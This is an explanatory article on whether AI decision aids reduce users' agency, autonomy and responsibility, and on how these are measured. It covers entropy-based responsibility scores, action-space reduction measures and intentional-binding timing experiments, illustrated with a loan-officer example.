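# Whether AI decision aids reduce users' autonomy and responsibility, and how perceived agency is measured

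## What agency, autonomy and responsibility mean when AI helps with a decision

AI decision aids are programs that recommend, rank or filter a person's options. For example, they may give a doctor a suggested diagnosis, a judge a risk score, or a recruiter a shortlist. Such a program is a cognitive aid if it supports the user's thinking (remembering, judging, choosing) and leaves the user formally in charge. Since the 1970s, philosophers have worried that people who rely on computers in this way give up some control over their choices or stop taking responsibility for them. Psychologists have tried to measure whether users feel such a loss, and engineers have tried to calculate whether it actually occurs. Their results often conflict, partly because they use "agency", "autonomy" and "responsibility" to mean different things.

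A loan officer might open a baker's application for money to open a second shop and see, at the top of the file, that an AI system recommends declining it. She reads the accounts, hesitates over a good last quarter, and clicks "decline". Her decision raises several questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Did the refusal feel like her own doing? Would she say it was if her manager asked the next day? Did she refuse for her own reasons? Would the outcome have been different without her? If the refusal was a mistake, who owes the baker an explanation?

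### Feeling in control and judging that one was

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their results. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes this experience from the facts of agency (who actually did what) and from the judgements people make about those facts. The feeling of agency is the unreflective part of the experience. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, describe it as automatically registering whether I am the one acting, before I form any belief about it. A judgement of agency is a person's considered answer, after the event, to whether they caused or controlled something. It is based largely on the feeling, but also on context and background knowledge, such as knowing that nobody else was in the room. If the loan officer has the feeling at all, she has it as she clicks. She makes the judgement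 later, when her manager asks, and can then weigh the recommendation, the bank's lending policy and her own hesitation.

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how far they caused or controlled an outcome. They measure the feeling of agency indirectly, most often through intentional binding, the tendency to experience a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. Both methods are open to question. Haggard observes that "Did you do that?" is an odd question when nobody else could have done it, and that people seldom make explicit judgements of agency outside law courts. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, disputes the evidence that a distinct feeling of agency exists. On the rival view, the brain checks movements against its predictions mostly unconsciously, without producing a distinct experience. If so, an indirect measure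 could change without any change in what the user feels.

People's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it within a single task. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants gave a computer a command, and the computer's action then produced an outcome. Going by their time estimates, participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers also asked participants directly, and they judged that they had caused the final outcome, as long as it was meaningful and their command was specific.

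For a loan officer, the final outcome is what matters. Haggard distinguishes control over a movement from control over its final outcome, using the example of someone who clicks a button on a travel website to arrange a trip abroad. Most laboratory findings about the feeling of agency concern control over the movement, and few experiments have dealt with control over final outcomes such as the trip.

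People can also misjudge their own control over what happens. In the "helping hands" experiment that Synofzik and colleagues recount, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands moved where theirs would normally appear. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported a high degree of agency over the other person's hands. An officer whose approvals change nothing may likewise feel in full control. People can make the opposite error too, feeling no control over something they caused, as Didion and colleagues found with the outcomes of commands. An officer who overrides the AI whenever she disagrees may still feel, after a day of ready-made recommendations, that she has decided very little.

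### Autonomy

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. In their example, a colleague named Jim had new video-conferencing equipment with no off switch for the camera or the microphone. He attached an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone. The equipment had deprived him of the choice of when other people could watch and listen, which he cared about, although he still had the sense of moving his own hands and running his own meetings.

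Agency and autonomy can also differ in the loan officer's case. Suppose the bank cuts the bonus of officers who depart from the recommendation too often. She clicks deliberately and would say the click felt like her own, but her reasons for it are the bank's. A second officer checks a year of results and then decides to let the system sort routine applications while she works on the difficult ones. She may feel little agency over any routine refusal, but she chose the arrangement for her own reasons. A loss of agency therefore doesn't establish a loss of autonomy. A questionnaire can't establish one either, because it measures perceived autonomy, the belief that one chooses by one's own reasons and values. The first officer may hold that belief sincerely and be mistaken.

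Computer scientists use "autonomy" in another sense. They usually call a system autonomous if it can perform complex tasks for long periods without a human, as Noorman notes in *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012). This definition doesn't involve reasons or values.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Writers on AI tend to borrow their distinctions between kinds of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, reproduces questions that separate the four: What made this happen? Whose duty was it to do something about it? Who is liable? Who must answer for it?

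Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible for an outcome if the actor was a cause of it, even if not the main one. An actor is a cause if their contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever the AI recommends refusal and an officer approves the recommendation. The recommendation, the approval and the bank's rule are together sufficient for refusal, but the other two are not sufficient without the approval. The officer is therefore a cause of every refusal she approves, even if she approves them all without reading them. Because this test only determines whether someone is a cause, it cannot show whether AI help makes people less responsible. That requires measuring how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome. An officer who approves every recommendation contributes almost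 nothing in this sense, since anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the result. Engineers have developed a measure of this contribution based on entropy, a mathematical expression of uncertainty.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that go with a position, such as the officer's duty to read the file. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be achievable with the abilities and support the actor has. Their example of an unachievable role is having to take over a self-driving car instantly. An officer who has forty seconds per file is in much the same situation.

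Legal responsibility is liability to pay compensation or face some other sanction. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm, as employers often are for their employees' negligence. The bank may therefore owe the baker damages even if the officer owes none.

Moral responsibility makes a person a proper target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but that it bears neither moral nor legal responsibility. It lacks moral responsibility, they argue, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *responsibility and automated decision making draft* (2023), points out that an applicant, such as the baker, can challenge a human decision-maker's reasoning, but that nobody gains anything by blaming a computer.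 Any moral responsibility the officer loses therefore does not pass to the AI. It falls to other people, such as the bank's managers or the system's developers, or to nobody, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004.

A person is usually morally responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and their action contributed to the harm. Noorman adds a third condition, the freedom to act, which she calls probably the most important and also one of the most contested. AI help can make a person more or less likely to meet the knowledge condition. Judges in several US states have relied on risk scores without fully understanding how they were calculated, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. But software can also find patterns in data that no analyst could process by hand, and a user who has seen such a pattern is harder to excuse.

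Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge the condition requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists proposed requirements ranging from awareness that the act is wrong, all things considered, to the capacity for awareness of what makes it wrong. Under the weakest requirement, an officer who could have checked the accounts but didn't bother is still blameworthy, however persuasive the recommendation was.

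Perceived responsibility is a separate concept, meaning how responsible people say they or others are for an outcome. Saying they are responsible may not change what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving vehicles in which respondents overall accepted responsibility for operating the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

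### Advisor and decision-maker

An AI system can be an advisor, which makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person, or a decision-maker, whose output is the final decision. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn made nearly the same distinction in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), between open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action that the user may reject, and closed-loop systems, which act on their own decisions without human oversight. They worried that users pass responsibility to computers.

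Coleman's older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Friedman and Kahn's argument that a computer cannot be a moral agent because it lacks intentions. They held that a program that interacts with users as if it were a person encourages them to treat it as one. Users are then more likely to believe, wrongly, that the computer is responsible for the outcome, especially with closed-loop systems and programs with a reputation for expertise. Friedman and Kahn recommended using open-loop systems, involving users in design, and building interfaces in which people handle files and objects directly instead of through a simulated intermediary.

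An open loop helps only if people use it. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. People were formally in charge throughout, and the crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly. According to Noorman, their captains did not object because they thought Aegis gave the Vincennes information that they lacked.

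Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem experimentally in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants watched an autonomous delivery drone and, at ten critical moments, had to pick an action from a list of six. A simulated AI left all six selectable for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the other three. Participants with a single action formally kept the decision because they could still reject that action, but in practice the AI had made it. Across the four groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was probably a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone.

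The researchers arranged the last flight so that every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less morally responsible for the crash than those who could choose from two, four or six. Those with several options did not know that none of them would prevent the crash. Having a choice increased their sense of responsibility even though it gave them no control over that crash.

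A system can also have less control over a decision than its formal role suggests. If a bank lets its system decline applications automatically but has officers reopen every case that a customer disputes, the system is closer to an advisor in those cases.

### Less than what?

Any claim that AI help reduces autonomy or responsibility compares it with a baseline. Researchers have used four baselines: deciding alone, with a human partner, with a simpler tool, and with a weaker form of AI help.

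Deciding alone is the obvious baseline and the one most likely to reveal a loss of agency, because any outside influence on a choice reduces the chooser's share in it. Our loan officer would also have contributed less if she had discussed the file with a colleague. Only a comparison with a human partner can show whether AI is special, and that comparison changes how some results can be interpreted. Didion and colleagues modelled their first experiment on one by Pfister and colleagues, in which one person's button press prompted another person to press a second button. In both experiments, the leader felt agency over the follower's action but not over its result. Giving instructions therefore seems to weaken the feeling of agency whether a person or a machine carries them out. By contrast, Obhi and Hall, whose work Didion and colleagues also review, found that both members of a human pair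 showed intentional binding, but that the effect did not appear in the same way when the partner was a computer.

Comparing an AI aid with a simpler tool, such as a checklist or a printed table of lending limits, shows what the AI adds. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports research by Louis Longin's team in which people divided responsibility between a human user and an AI assistant, but not between a user and an instrument without AI.

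Faas and colleagues' drone experiment used weaker AI help as its baseline. Cutting the selectable actions from six to four or two did not significantly change perceived responsibility, but cutting them to one did. A study that compared only six actions with two would have missed this effect.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose researchers ask 100 loan officers to rate their control over a decision from 1 to 7. The ratings average 5.0 among the 50 who decide alone and 4.6 among the 50 who decide with an AI recommendation. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from its group's average, is 1.0 in each group. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d is 0.4 here. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

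The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this big, in either direction, if AI help had no effect. Here p = .048, just below the conventional threshold of .05, so the researchers could call the result statistically significant. It is also a marginal effect, meaning one close to the threshold, whether above or below it. If one officer in the AI group had answered one point higher, p would have been about .06. A p-value is not the probability that the result is due to chance, and a value above .05 does not show that there is no effect.

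A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. If researchers ran the same study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from barely above 0 to 0.8 points, so the AI may have lowered the officers' scores by almost nothing or by a good deal. Changing the number of officers while keeping the same averages would leave the effect size at 0.4 but change the interval and p. With 200 officers in each group, the interval would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.6 and p would drop below .001. With 20 in each, p would be about .2.

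The example has a between-subject design, in which each person experiences only one condition. Faas and colleagues also used this design, with about 70 people in each of four groups. They had calculated beforehand that 271 participants would give them a 95 percent chance (called statistical power) of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a within-subject design, the same people decide both alone and with the AI. Each officer serves as her own baseline, so a tendency to rate everything highly doesn't distort the comparison. If the officers' two ratings correlated at .7, fifty people who did both tasks would give an interval nearly as narrow as 400 people in separate groups.

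The drawback is that one condition can affect the next. An officer who has just worked with recommendations may rate her control differently when she works without them, and by the second round she may have guessed what the researchers are looking for. Experimenters usually vary the order of the conditions, which balances out the first problem but doesn't stop participants from guessing the study's purpose.

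## Calculating how much of a decision is the user's own

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, introduced the entropy-based measure of a user's contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when everything the automated system did is known. The share is 0 if the system's output fully determines the outcome and 1 if it gives no information about it. The measure is an average over many decisions and does not capture how the person felt while making them.

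### From entropy to a score

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which of several things will happen. For a choice X whose options each have a probability p(x), the formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the loan officer approves half of her files and declines half, H(X) is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she declines 90 percent, it is 0.47 bits, because a guess of "decline" will usually be right. If she declines everything, it is 0.

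Now let Y be the system's recommendation. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her choice that remains once one knows the recommendation. For an AI system that classifies cases and leaves the decision to a person, Douer and Meyer's measure is:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

To find H(X|Y), one counts how often each combination of recommendation and choice occurs, calculates the entropy of those combinations, H(X,Y), and subtracts the entropy of the recommendations, H(Y).

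Suppose the system recommends approving 500 of 1,000 files and refusing the other 500, and the officer follows it 90 percent of the time in both cases. She then approves 450 files with the system and 50 against it, and refuses 450 with it and 50 against it. These four combinations have an entropy of 1.47 bits. Subtracting the recommendations' 1 bit of entropy leaves 0.47 bits. Her choices also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit and her score is 0.47. Her score would be 1 if she followed the system 50 percent of the time, about 0.08 at 99 percent, and 0 at 100 percent.

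The score measures how unpredictable the officer's decisions are given the system's recommendations, not the share of files she decided herself. She scored 0.47 although she departed from the recommendation in only 10 percent of the files. An officer who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would score 0, the same as one who always followed it.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the formula's numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The 2018 paper correctly gives it as H(X,Y) − H(Y). Both versions give the same result in the example above because both entropies are 1. They give different results for an officer who declines everything the system recommends declining, plus a random half of what it recommends approving. Her correct score is 0.62, but the misprinted formula gives 0.85.

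### What the model predicts

The formula can describe past choices, but Douer and Meyer mainly wanted to predict a user's share while a system is still being designed. To do this, they used signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and machines use unclear evidence to distinguish two kinds of things. Its measure of ability, d′, is the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for one kind and the average for the other. A detector with a d′ of 0 is guessing. If a detector is equally accurate with both kinds, it classifies 69 percent of cases correctly with a d′ of 1 and 87 percent with a d′ of 2.3.

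The prediction requires the d′ of the user and of the system, the frequency of each kind of case, and how bad each kind of error is. It also assumes an ideal user, who knows how accurate the system is and gives its output the right weight.

Douer and Meyer prove that such a user's share falls as the system improves and rises as the user improves. In their main numerical example, the share drops below 20 percent once the system's d′ is more than double the user's. If the two are equally able, the user's share is 60 to 80 percent when both are poor and 40 to 60 percent when both are good, since a poor system has little to add. The user's share can also rise when the designers' priorities differ from the user's, because a rational user then has reason to disregard even a very capable system. With a system three times as sensitive as its user, the share is below 10 percent if the designers and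 the user weigh the errors alike, but 40 to 50 percent if their thresholds for raising an alarm differ more than tenfold.

Better AI help reduces causal responsibility in this model because a sensible user relies on it more. Douer and Meyer see this as a warning about rules that require a "human in the loop". Their example is a weapon that picks out targets automatically. If time pressure plays no part, the operator's score is the same whether they must approve each attack or may only veto it, because they receive the same information either way. An operator who knows only what the weapon reports contributes almost nothing in both arrangements.

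### Two laboratory experiments

Real users are not ideal, so Douer and Meyer compared the predictions with what people did in a simulated quality-control job. On each trial, participants saw a rectangle that stood for a factory product and had to accept or reject it. Forty percent of the products were defective. These tended to be longer than the good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square turned red if a classification system classified the product as defective and green if it didn't. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

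Sixty students took part in the first experiment. Half did a hard version of the task, which gave them a d′ of 1, and half did an easy version, which gave them a d′ of 2.3. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak system (d′ of 1) and 100 with a strong one (d′ of 2.3), with the first 50 of each mainly for practice. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong systems. One was set to weight the two kinds of error in line with the participants' payoffs. The other caught nearly every defective product but also flagged 65 percent of the good ones, as if its designers cared far more about missed defects than about false alarms.

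Douer and Meyer then applied their formula to the participants' actual choices to get a measured share. They also asked the participants to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
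| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

People's share of the decision fell when the system was better, as the model predicts. In the first experiment, the measured share was 31 points lower with the strong system than with the weak one among weak participants, and 25 points lower among strong participants (p < .0001).

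The correlations that Douer and Meyer report are less informative than they look. Predicted and measured shares correlated at r = .98, and measured shares and self-ratings at r = .94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both correlations were calculated from the six averages in the table, which leave out all differences between individuals, and every participant contributed to two of those averages. Two sets of numbers can also correlate highly without matching. In a straight line fitted to the six pairs of predicted and measured shares, the measured share rises by only about 0.6 points for each point of the predicted share.

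In both experiments, the model's prediction was badly wrong in one situation. Weak participants with a strong system that had the same priorities should have kept 12 percent of the causal responsibility, but they kept 46 percent in one experiment and 43 percent in the other. They relied too little on the system. With its help they reached an effective d′ of 2.0, but the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the colour of the square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability.

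The self-ratings also need careful interpretation because they averaged three statements about reliance, such as having used the system's indications to choose an action, and none of the three mentioned responsibility. A separate item asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak participants who had used the strong system gave this item an average of 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, although an ideal user's share was 12 percent. Their view of the system's quality best explained how they rated their own contribution, and their actual contribution mattered less.

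### Testing the measure

Random choices can raise the score as much as good judgement can. Suppose an officer who follows every recommendation begins to reverse one in ten at random. Her score rises from 0 to 0.47, while the bank's decisions probably get worse. If she tossed a coin for every file, she would score 1, the maximum. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that no noise arises inside the combined system, so that any remaining uncertainty reflects the person's own information and judgement. That assumption fails when people are tired or inconsistent. In five of the six rows of the table, the measured share is higher than the predicted one, and some of the excess may come from inconsistency.

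The formula can also understate a user's contribution when she agrees with the system. An officer who reads every file closely and ends up agreeing with an accurate system 99 percent of the time scores 0.08, the same as a colleague who reads nothing and accidentally overrides the system once in a hundred files. The formula also lowers the score of an officer who never sees the recommendation. If good and bad applications are equally common, and she and the system each judge 90 percent of them correctly, with unrelated errors, they will agree on 82 percent of files, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. Her score is then 0.68, although the system had no influence on her. H(X|Y) measures how closely two sets of decisions match, and they can match because both parties are responding to the same facts.

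*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an operator's decisions in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full container as empty. The researchers calculated that 99.975 percent of alerts are true. The operator's own impression of whether a container is empty is right about 90 percent of the time, so even when he suspects a false alarm, the container is almost certainly empty. Checking an empty container wastes 750 shekels of production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040 shekels on average. He should therefore always obey the alert, which puts his causal responsibility at zero.

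The researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held him responsible, but a control-room operator disagreed. The researchers call these five opinions anecdotal, but the supervisor had a point. The supervisor had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. The figure of 99.975 percent is an average over all alerts, and an alert so soon after a refill is much more likely to be false. The operator's score of zero measures his usual contribution, so it doesn't account for the fact that he could have called the supervisor that morning to check.

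The measure also leaves out the decision to use the system. The officer who checked a year of results before letting the system sort routine applications made a considered choice, but her score on those files is close to 0. The measure doesn't count the bank's decision to buy the system either.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) calculates the blame for the decision to adopt an AI system. It compares a process in which people decide every case with one in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Adopting the AI is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a wrong decision more likely, with a discount for the costs it saves. If people alone got 5 percent of cases wrong and the combined process got 7 percent wrong, the blame before the discount would be 0.02. If the AI reduced errors, the blame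 would be 0.

Qi and colleagues assign responsibility for a mistake by considering whether people working alone would also have made it. If not, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases to people are responsible. If so, and the AI had passed the case to a person, that person is responsible. This spares users the blame for mistakes in cases they never saw. But it requires knowing what they would have decided in those cases, and it assigns responsibility to the AI itself, which Porter and colleagues reject for moral and legal responsibility.

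### Judging a single decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than 2 billion dollars through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask when ignoring a warning deserves punishment. Their original formula relies on entropy, which depends on how often things happen, so it can't be applied to a single event, and they propose two other measures.

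One method estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three probabilities that something is wrong, based on the system's information alone, the person's information alone, and both together. The closer the combined probability is to the person's own, the larger the person's share. If both sources give the same probability, each gets half, so the person receives more credit for agreeing with the system than under the entropy formula.

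In their example, a fifth of all cases are real problems. The system raises an alarm, which alone would make the probability of a problem 72 percent. The person has seen strong evidence against a problem, which alone would make the probability 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent, so the person supplied 79 percent of the information. The person ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real.

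The second measure rates how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew at the time. It compares the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best available one. Ignoring the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6 and obeying it −8.4, so ignoring it scores 1, which means it was fully reasonable despite the bad result. A person can therefore have a large share in a harmful decision without having decided badly, which the 2018 formula could not express.

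Both measures assume that the person combined the evidence correctly, since nobody can observe another person's probability estimates. The reasonableness score also depends on the units of the payoffs, because it uses an exponential function. In the example, obeying the alarm scores practically 0. Dividing every payoff by ten, as if counting in tens of dollars instead of dollars, raises the score to 0.2, though the decision is the same.

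### Measuring how far one agent narrows another's options

A recommendation leaves every option open, but many AI systems filter options out. A measure from research on robots and traffic fits that case better. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, calculate how far one agent's action shrinks the set of moves that another can make without a collision. They call the measure FeAR, and its core is a simple fraction:

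FeAR = (options if the first agent had acted as expected − options left by its actual action) / options if it had acted as expected

In the main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. The U-turn removes 30 percent of the safe ways the pedestrian could have sped up, slowed down or turned if the robot had kept its speed and direction. The robot therefore scores 0.3 for the pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian keeps 0.7. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10 percent more room, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. A negative score means an agent has given another more options.

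George and colleagues contrast FeAR with Douer and Meyer's approach, which splits responsibility for an outcome between a human and a machine. FeAR treats people and machines alike and applies to a single moment, whether or not anything goes wrong. It doesn't depend on what the affected person then does, so random behaviour can't raise that person's score. But it would miss persuasion, so an advisor that talked the loan officer into every refusal would score 0 if it left both buttons working.

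The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues shows how the fraction might work for decision aids. If we treat the full menu of six actions as the expected one, an AI that leaves four actions selectable scores 0.33, one that leaves two scores 0.67, and one that leaves a single action scores 0.83. Participants felt less responsible only when a single action was left, so their sense of responsibility did not fall with each reduction in options.

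This calculation depends on what counts as expected. If four actions were normally available, cutting them to two would score 0.5. George and colleagues show that the same movements can look considerate under one norm and pushy under another, and they describe the choice of acceptable norms as an open problem.

FeAR also fails when two agents block the same options. If two vehicles close in on a third from opposite sides, each scores 0, because the third would still be trapped if either of them had stayed put. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) address this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by scoring groups as well as individuals, then ranking the members by whether they restrict others alone, jointly, or only in combination with someone else's action. The same problem could arise at a bank if a credit check and a fraud check each disabled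 the "approve" button on the baker's file. Each check would score 0 alone, since the other would have disabled the button anyway, but together they would score 0.5 for removing one of the officer's two options.

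## Timing experiments on the feeling of control

A loan officer whose causal responsibility is close to zero may still feel that every refusal is her own doing. Formulas for her contribution don't measure that feeling, and if a researcher asks her about it, she gives a considered judgement rather than a direct report of the feeling. Intentional binding, first described by Patrick Haggard and his colleagues in 2002, is an indirect measure. When people pressed a button and a tone followed, they perceived the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the gap between them seemed shorter. When something else moved the finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, the gap tended to seem longer. Researchers take more binding, meaning a greater perceived shortening of the gap, to indicate a stronger feeling of agency.

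### Two ways to measure binding

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, brought the method into research on how people use computers. They describe two procedures. The older one takes its name from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. Participants watch a small clock on a screen, whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. They press a button whenever they like, hear a beep a quarter of a second later, and report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. Because people misread such a clock anyway, they also complete trials with a press but no beep, and trials with a beep but no press. Each of the four measurements usually takes about 40 trials. If the error is the reported time minus the actual time, then:

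action binding = error for a press that causes a beep − error for a press alone

outcome binding = error for a beep alone − error for a beep after a press

total binding = action binding + outcome binding

(Coyle and colleagues print the error the other way round, as actual minus reported time. That would make ordinary binding negative, although the values they report are positive.)

Suppose a participant reads the clock perfectly when there is only a press or only a beep. On a trial with both, she presses at 1,000 milliseconds and reports 1,010. On another trial with both, the beep sounds at 1,250 and she reports 1,215. Her action binding is 10 milliseconds and her outcome binding is 35, so she experiences the 250-millisecond gap as 205 milliseconds. Coyle and colleagues found that total binding averaged 43 milliseconds when 18 people pressed a key, and 109 when the same people triggered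 the beep by tapping their own forearm. They concluded that people feel more agency when they use their skin as the input device.

In the second procedure, interval estimation, participants only estimate the length of the gap. In one trial of the second experiment by Didion and colleagues, a participant might press the left arrow key. Half a second later a synthetic voice says "left", and 400 milliseconds after that a ghost-shaped character moves left and collects ten points. The participant then estimates one of the two gaps. If she guesses 350 milliseconds for the second, her error is −50 milliseconds, and a negative error counts as binding. This procedure is quicker than the clock and leaves people's eyes free for the task, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted. Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust than the clock, and better suited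 to comparing conditions than to measuring how much binding a single condition produces.

### Early experiments on automation

Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation to study computer-assisted movement. Their 24 participants chose one of two targets, moved a mouse cursor to it from the centre of the screen, clicked on it, and estimated the delay before a beep. A program pulled the cursor towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high strength, or not at all. At the highest setting, the cursor travelled to the target by itself once it left the starting area.

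The average error was −17 milliseconds without help, −16 with mild help, +10 with medium help and +5 with high help. The researchers had expected agency to decline gradually, but instead suggested a tipping point, below which a computer can assist people without reducing their feeling of control. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so noticing it did not by itself weaken binding. The evidence for a tipping point is weak, because the overall test gave p = .05, at the threshold of significance, and of the steps between neighbouring levels, only the one from mild to medium help was significant.

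The cursor program helped people reach a target that they had chosen themselves. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, automated the choice as well. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route in the first condition, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and pressed a button to engage it. In the second condition the system chose the heading, in the third it also set it, and in the fourth it did everything while participants watched. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message announced whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay.

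Participants' time estimates grew longer with each step of automation, and their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre fell. The correlation between the two measures, calculated separately for each participant, averaged −0.84, though each calculation used only four pairs of numbers. Berberian and colleagues took this agreement as support for using binding to measure agency.

Participants made the same final button press in the first three conditions, yet the gap after it seemed longer when the system had picked the heading. Of the early results, this one bears most directly on decision aids, because a system that picks a heading for a person to approve is an advisor. Differences in mental load could also explain the result, since mental load can alter time estimates, and working out a heading and dialling it in takes different mental work from approving one. The fully automatic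 condition is even harder to compare with the others because it had no button press, so participants timed the gap from a green light and a sound. At the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, the level of automation made no significant difference.

### Giving a computer an instruction

People who use AI systems often give an instruction and leave the rest to the machine, and Didion and colleagues designed their experiments around this sequence. The first experiment ran online, with 35 participants in the analysis. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose. They underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, as in many earlier experiments, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement (p = .005). For the gap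 between the beep and the voice, which was the computer's response, the average error did not differ significantly from zero (p = .333).

The researchers suspected that the beep had interfered and that participants had not cared where the square went. For the second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, they removed the beep and replaced the square with the ghost, which gained or lost points. The computer's voice now followed the key press directly, and the gap between them showed binding, with an average error of −41.9 milliseconds (p = .006). The gap between the voice and the ghost's movement had an average error of +30.6 milliseconds (p = .059). Didion and colleagues describe this second result as no binding and conclude that participants had no feeling of agency over the final outcome.

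The 95 percent confidence interval for the error in this second gap runs from about −1 to +62 milliseconds, so the result fits badly with any real shortening of the gap and quite well with a lengthening. The first experiment also found a lengthening, as did earlier researchers after involuntary movements. If the zero point can be trusted, it is fair to describe the result as "no binding" but not as "accurate timing".

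The zero point is the weaker part of the argument. People tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so Didion and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the error from the length of the gap, and analysed the remaining errors. These average zero across all the trials used to fit the line. If the researchers fitted one line to both gaps, as their description suggests, a negative average for one gap more or less forces a positive average for the other. Zero then represents the typical error for a gap of that length in this experiment, rather than an accurate estimate. The researchers mention that the uncorrected errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern, which somewhat supports their argument. But neither experiment included trials in which the computer spoke and moved the character without any instruction, so they provide no benchmark for a chain of events that the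 participant did not start. It is safer to conclude that the first gap seemed shorter than the second, relative to their real lengths (p < .001).

After every 18 trials, participants also directly rated, from 0 to 4, the extent to which they had caused the character to move. Most gave high ratings when they had picked the direction with the arrow keys and low ones when they had used the space bar, whether the space bar had won or lost them points. But their time estimates did not differ significantly between the arrow keys and the space bar, so interval estimation did not detect the large effect that picking the direction had on their ratings.

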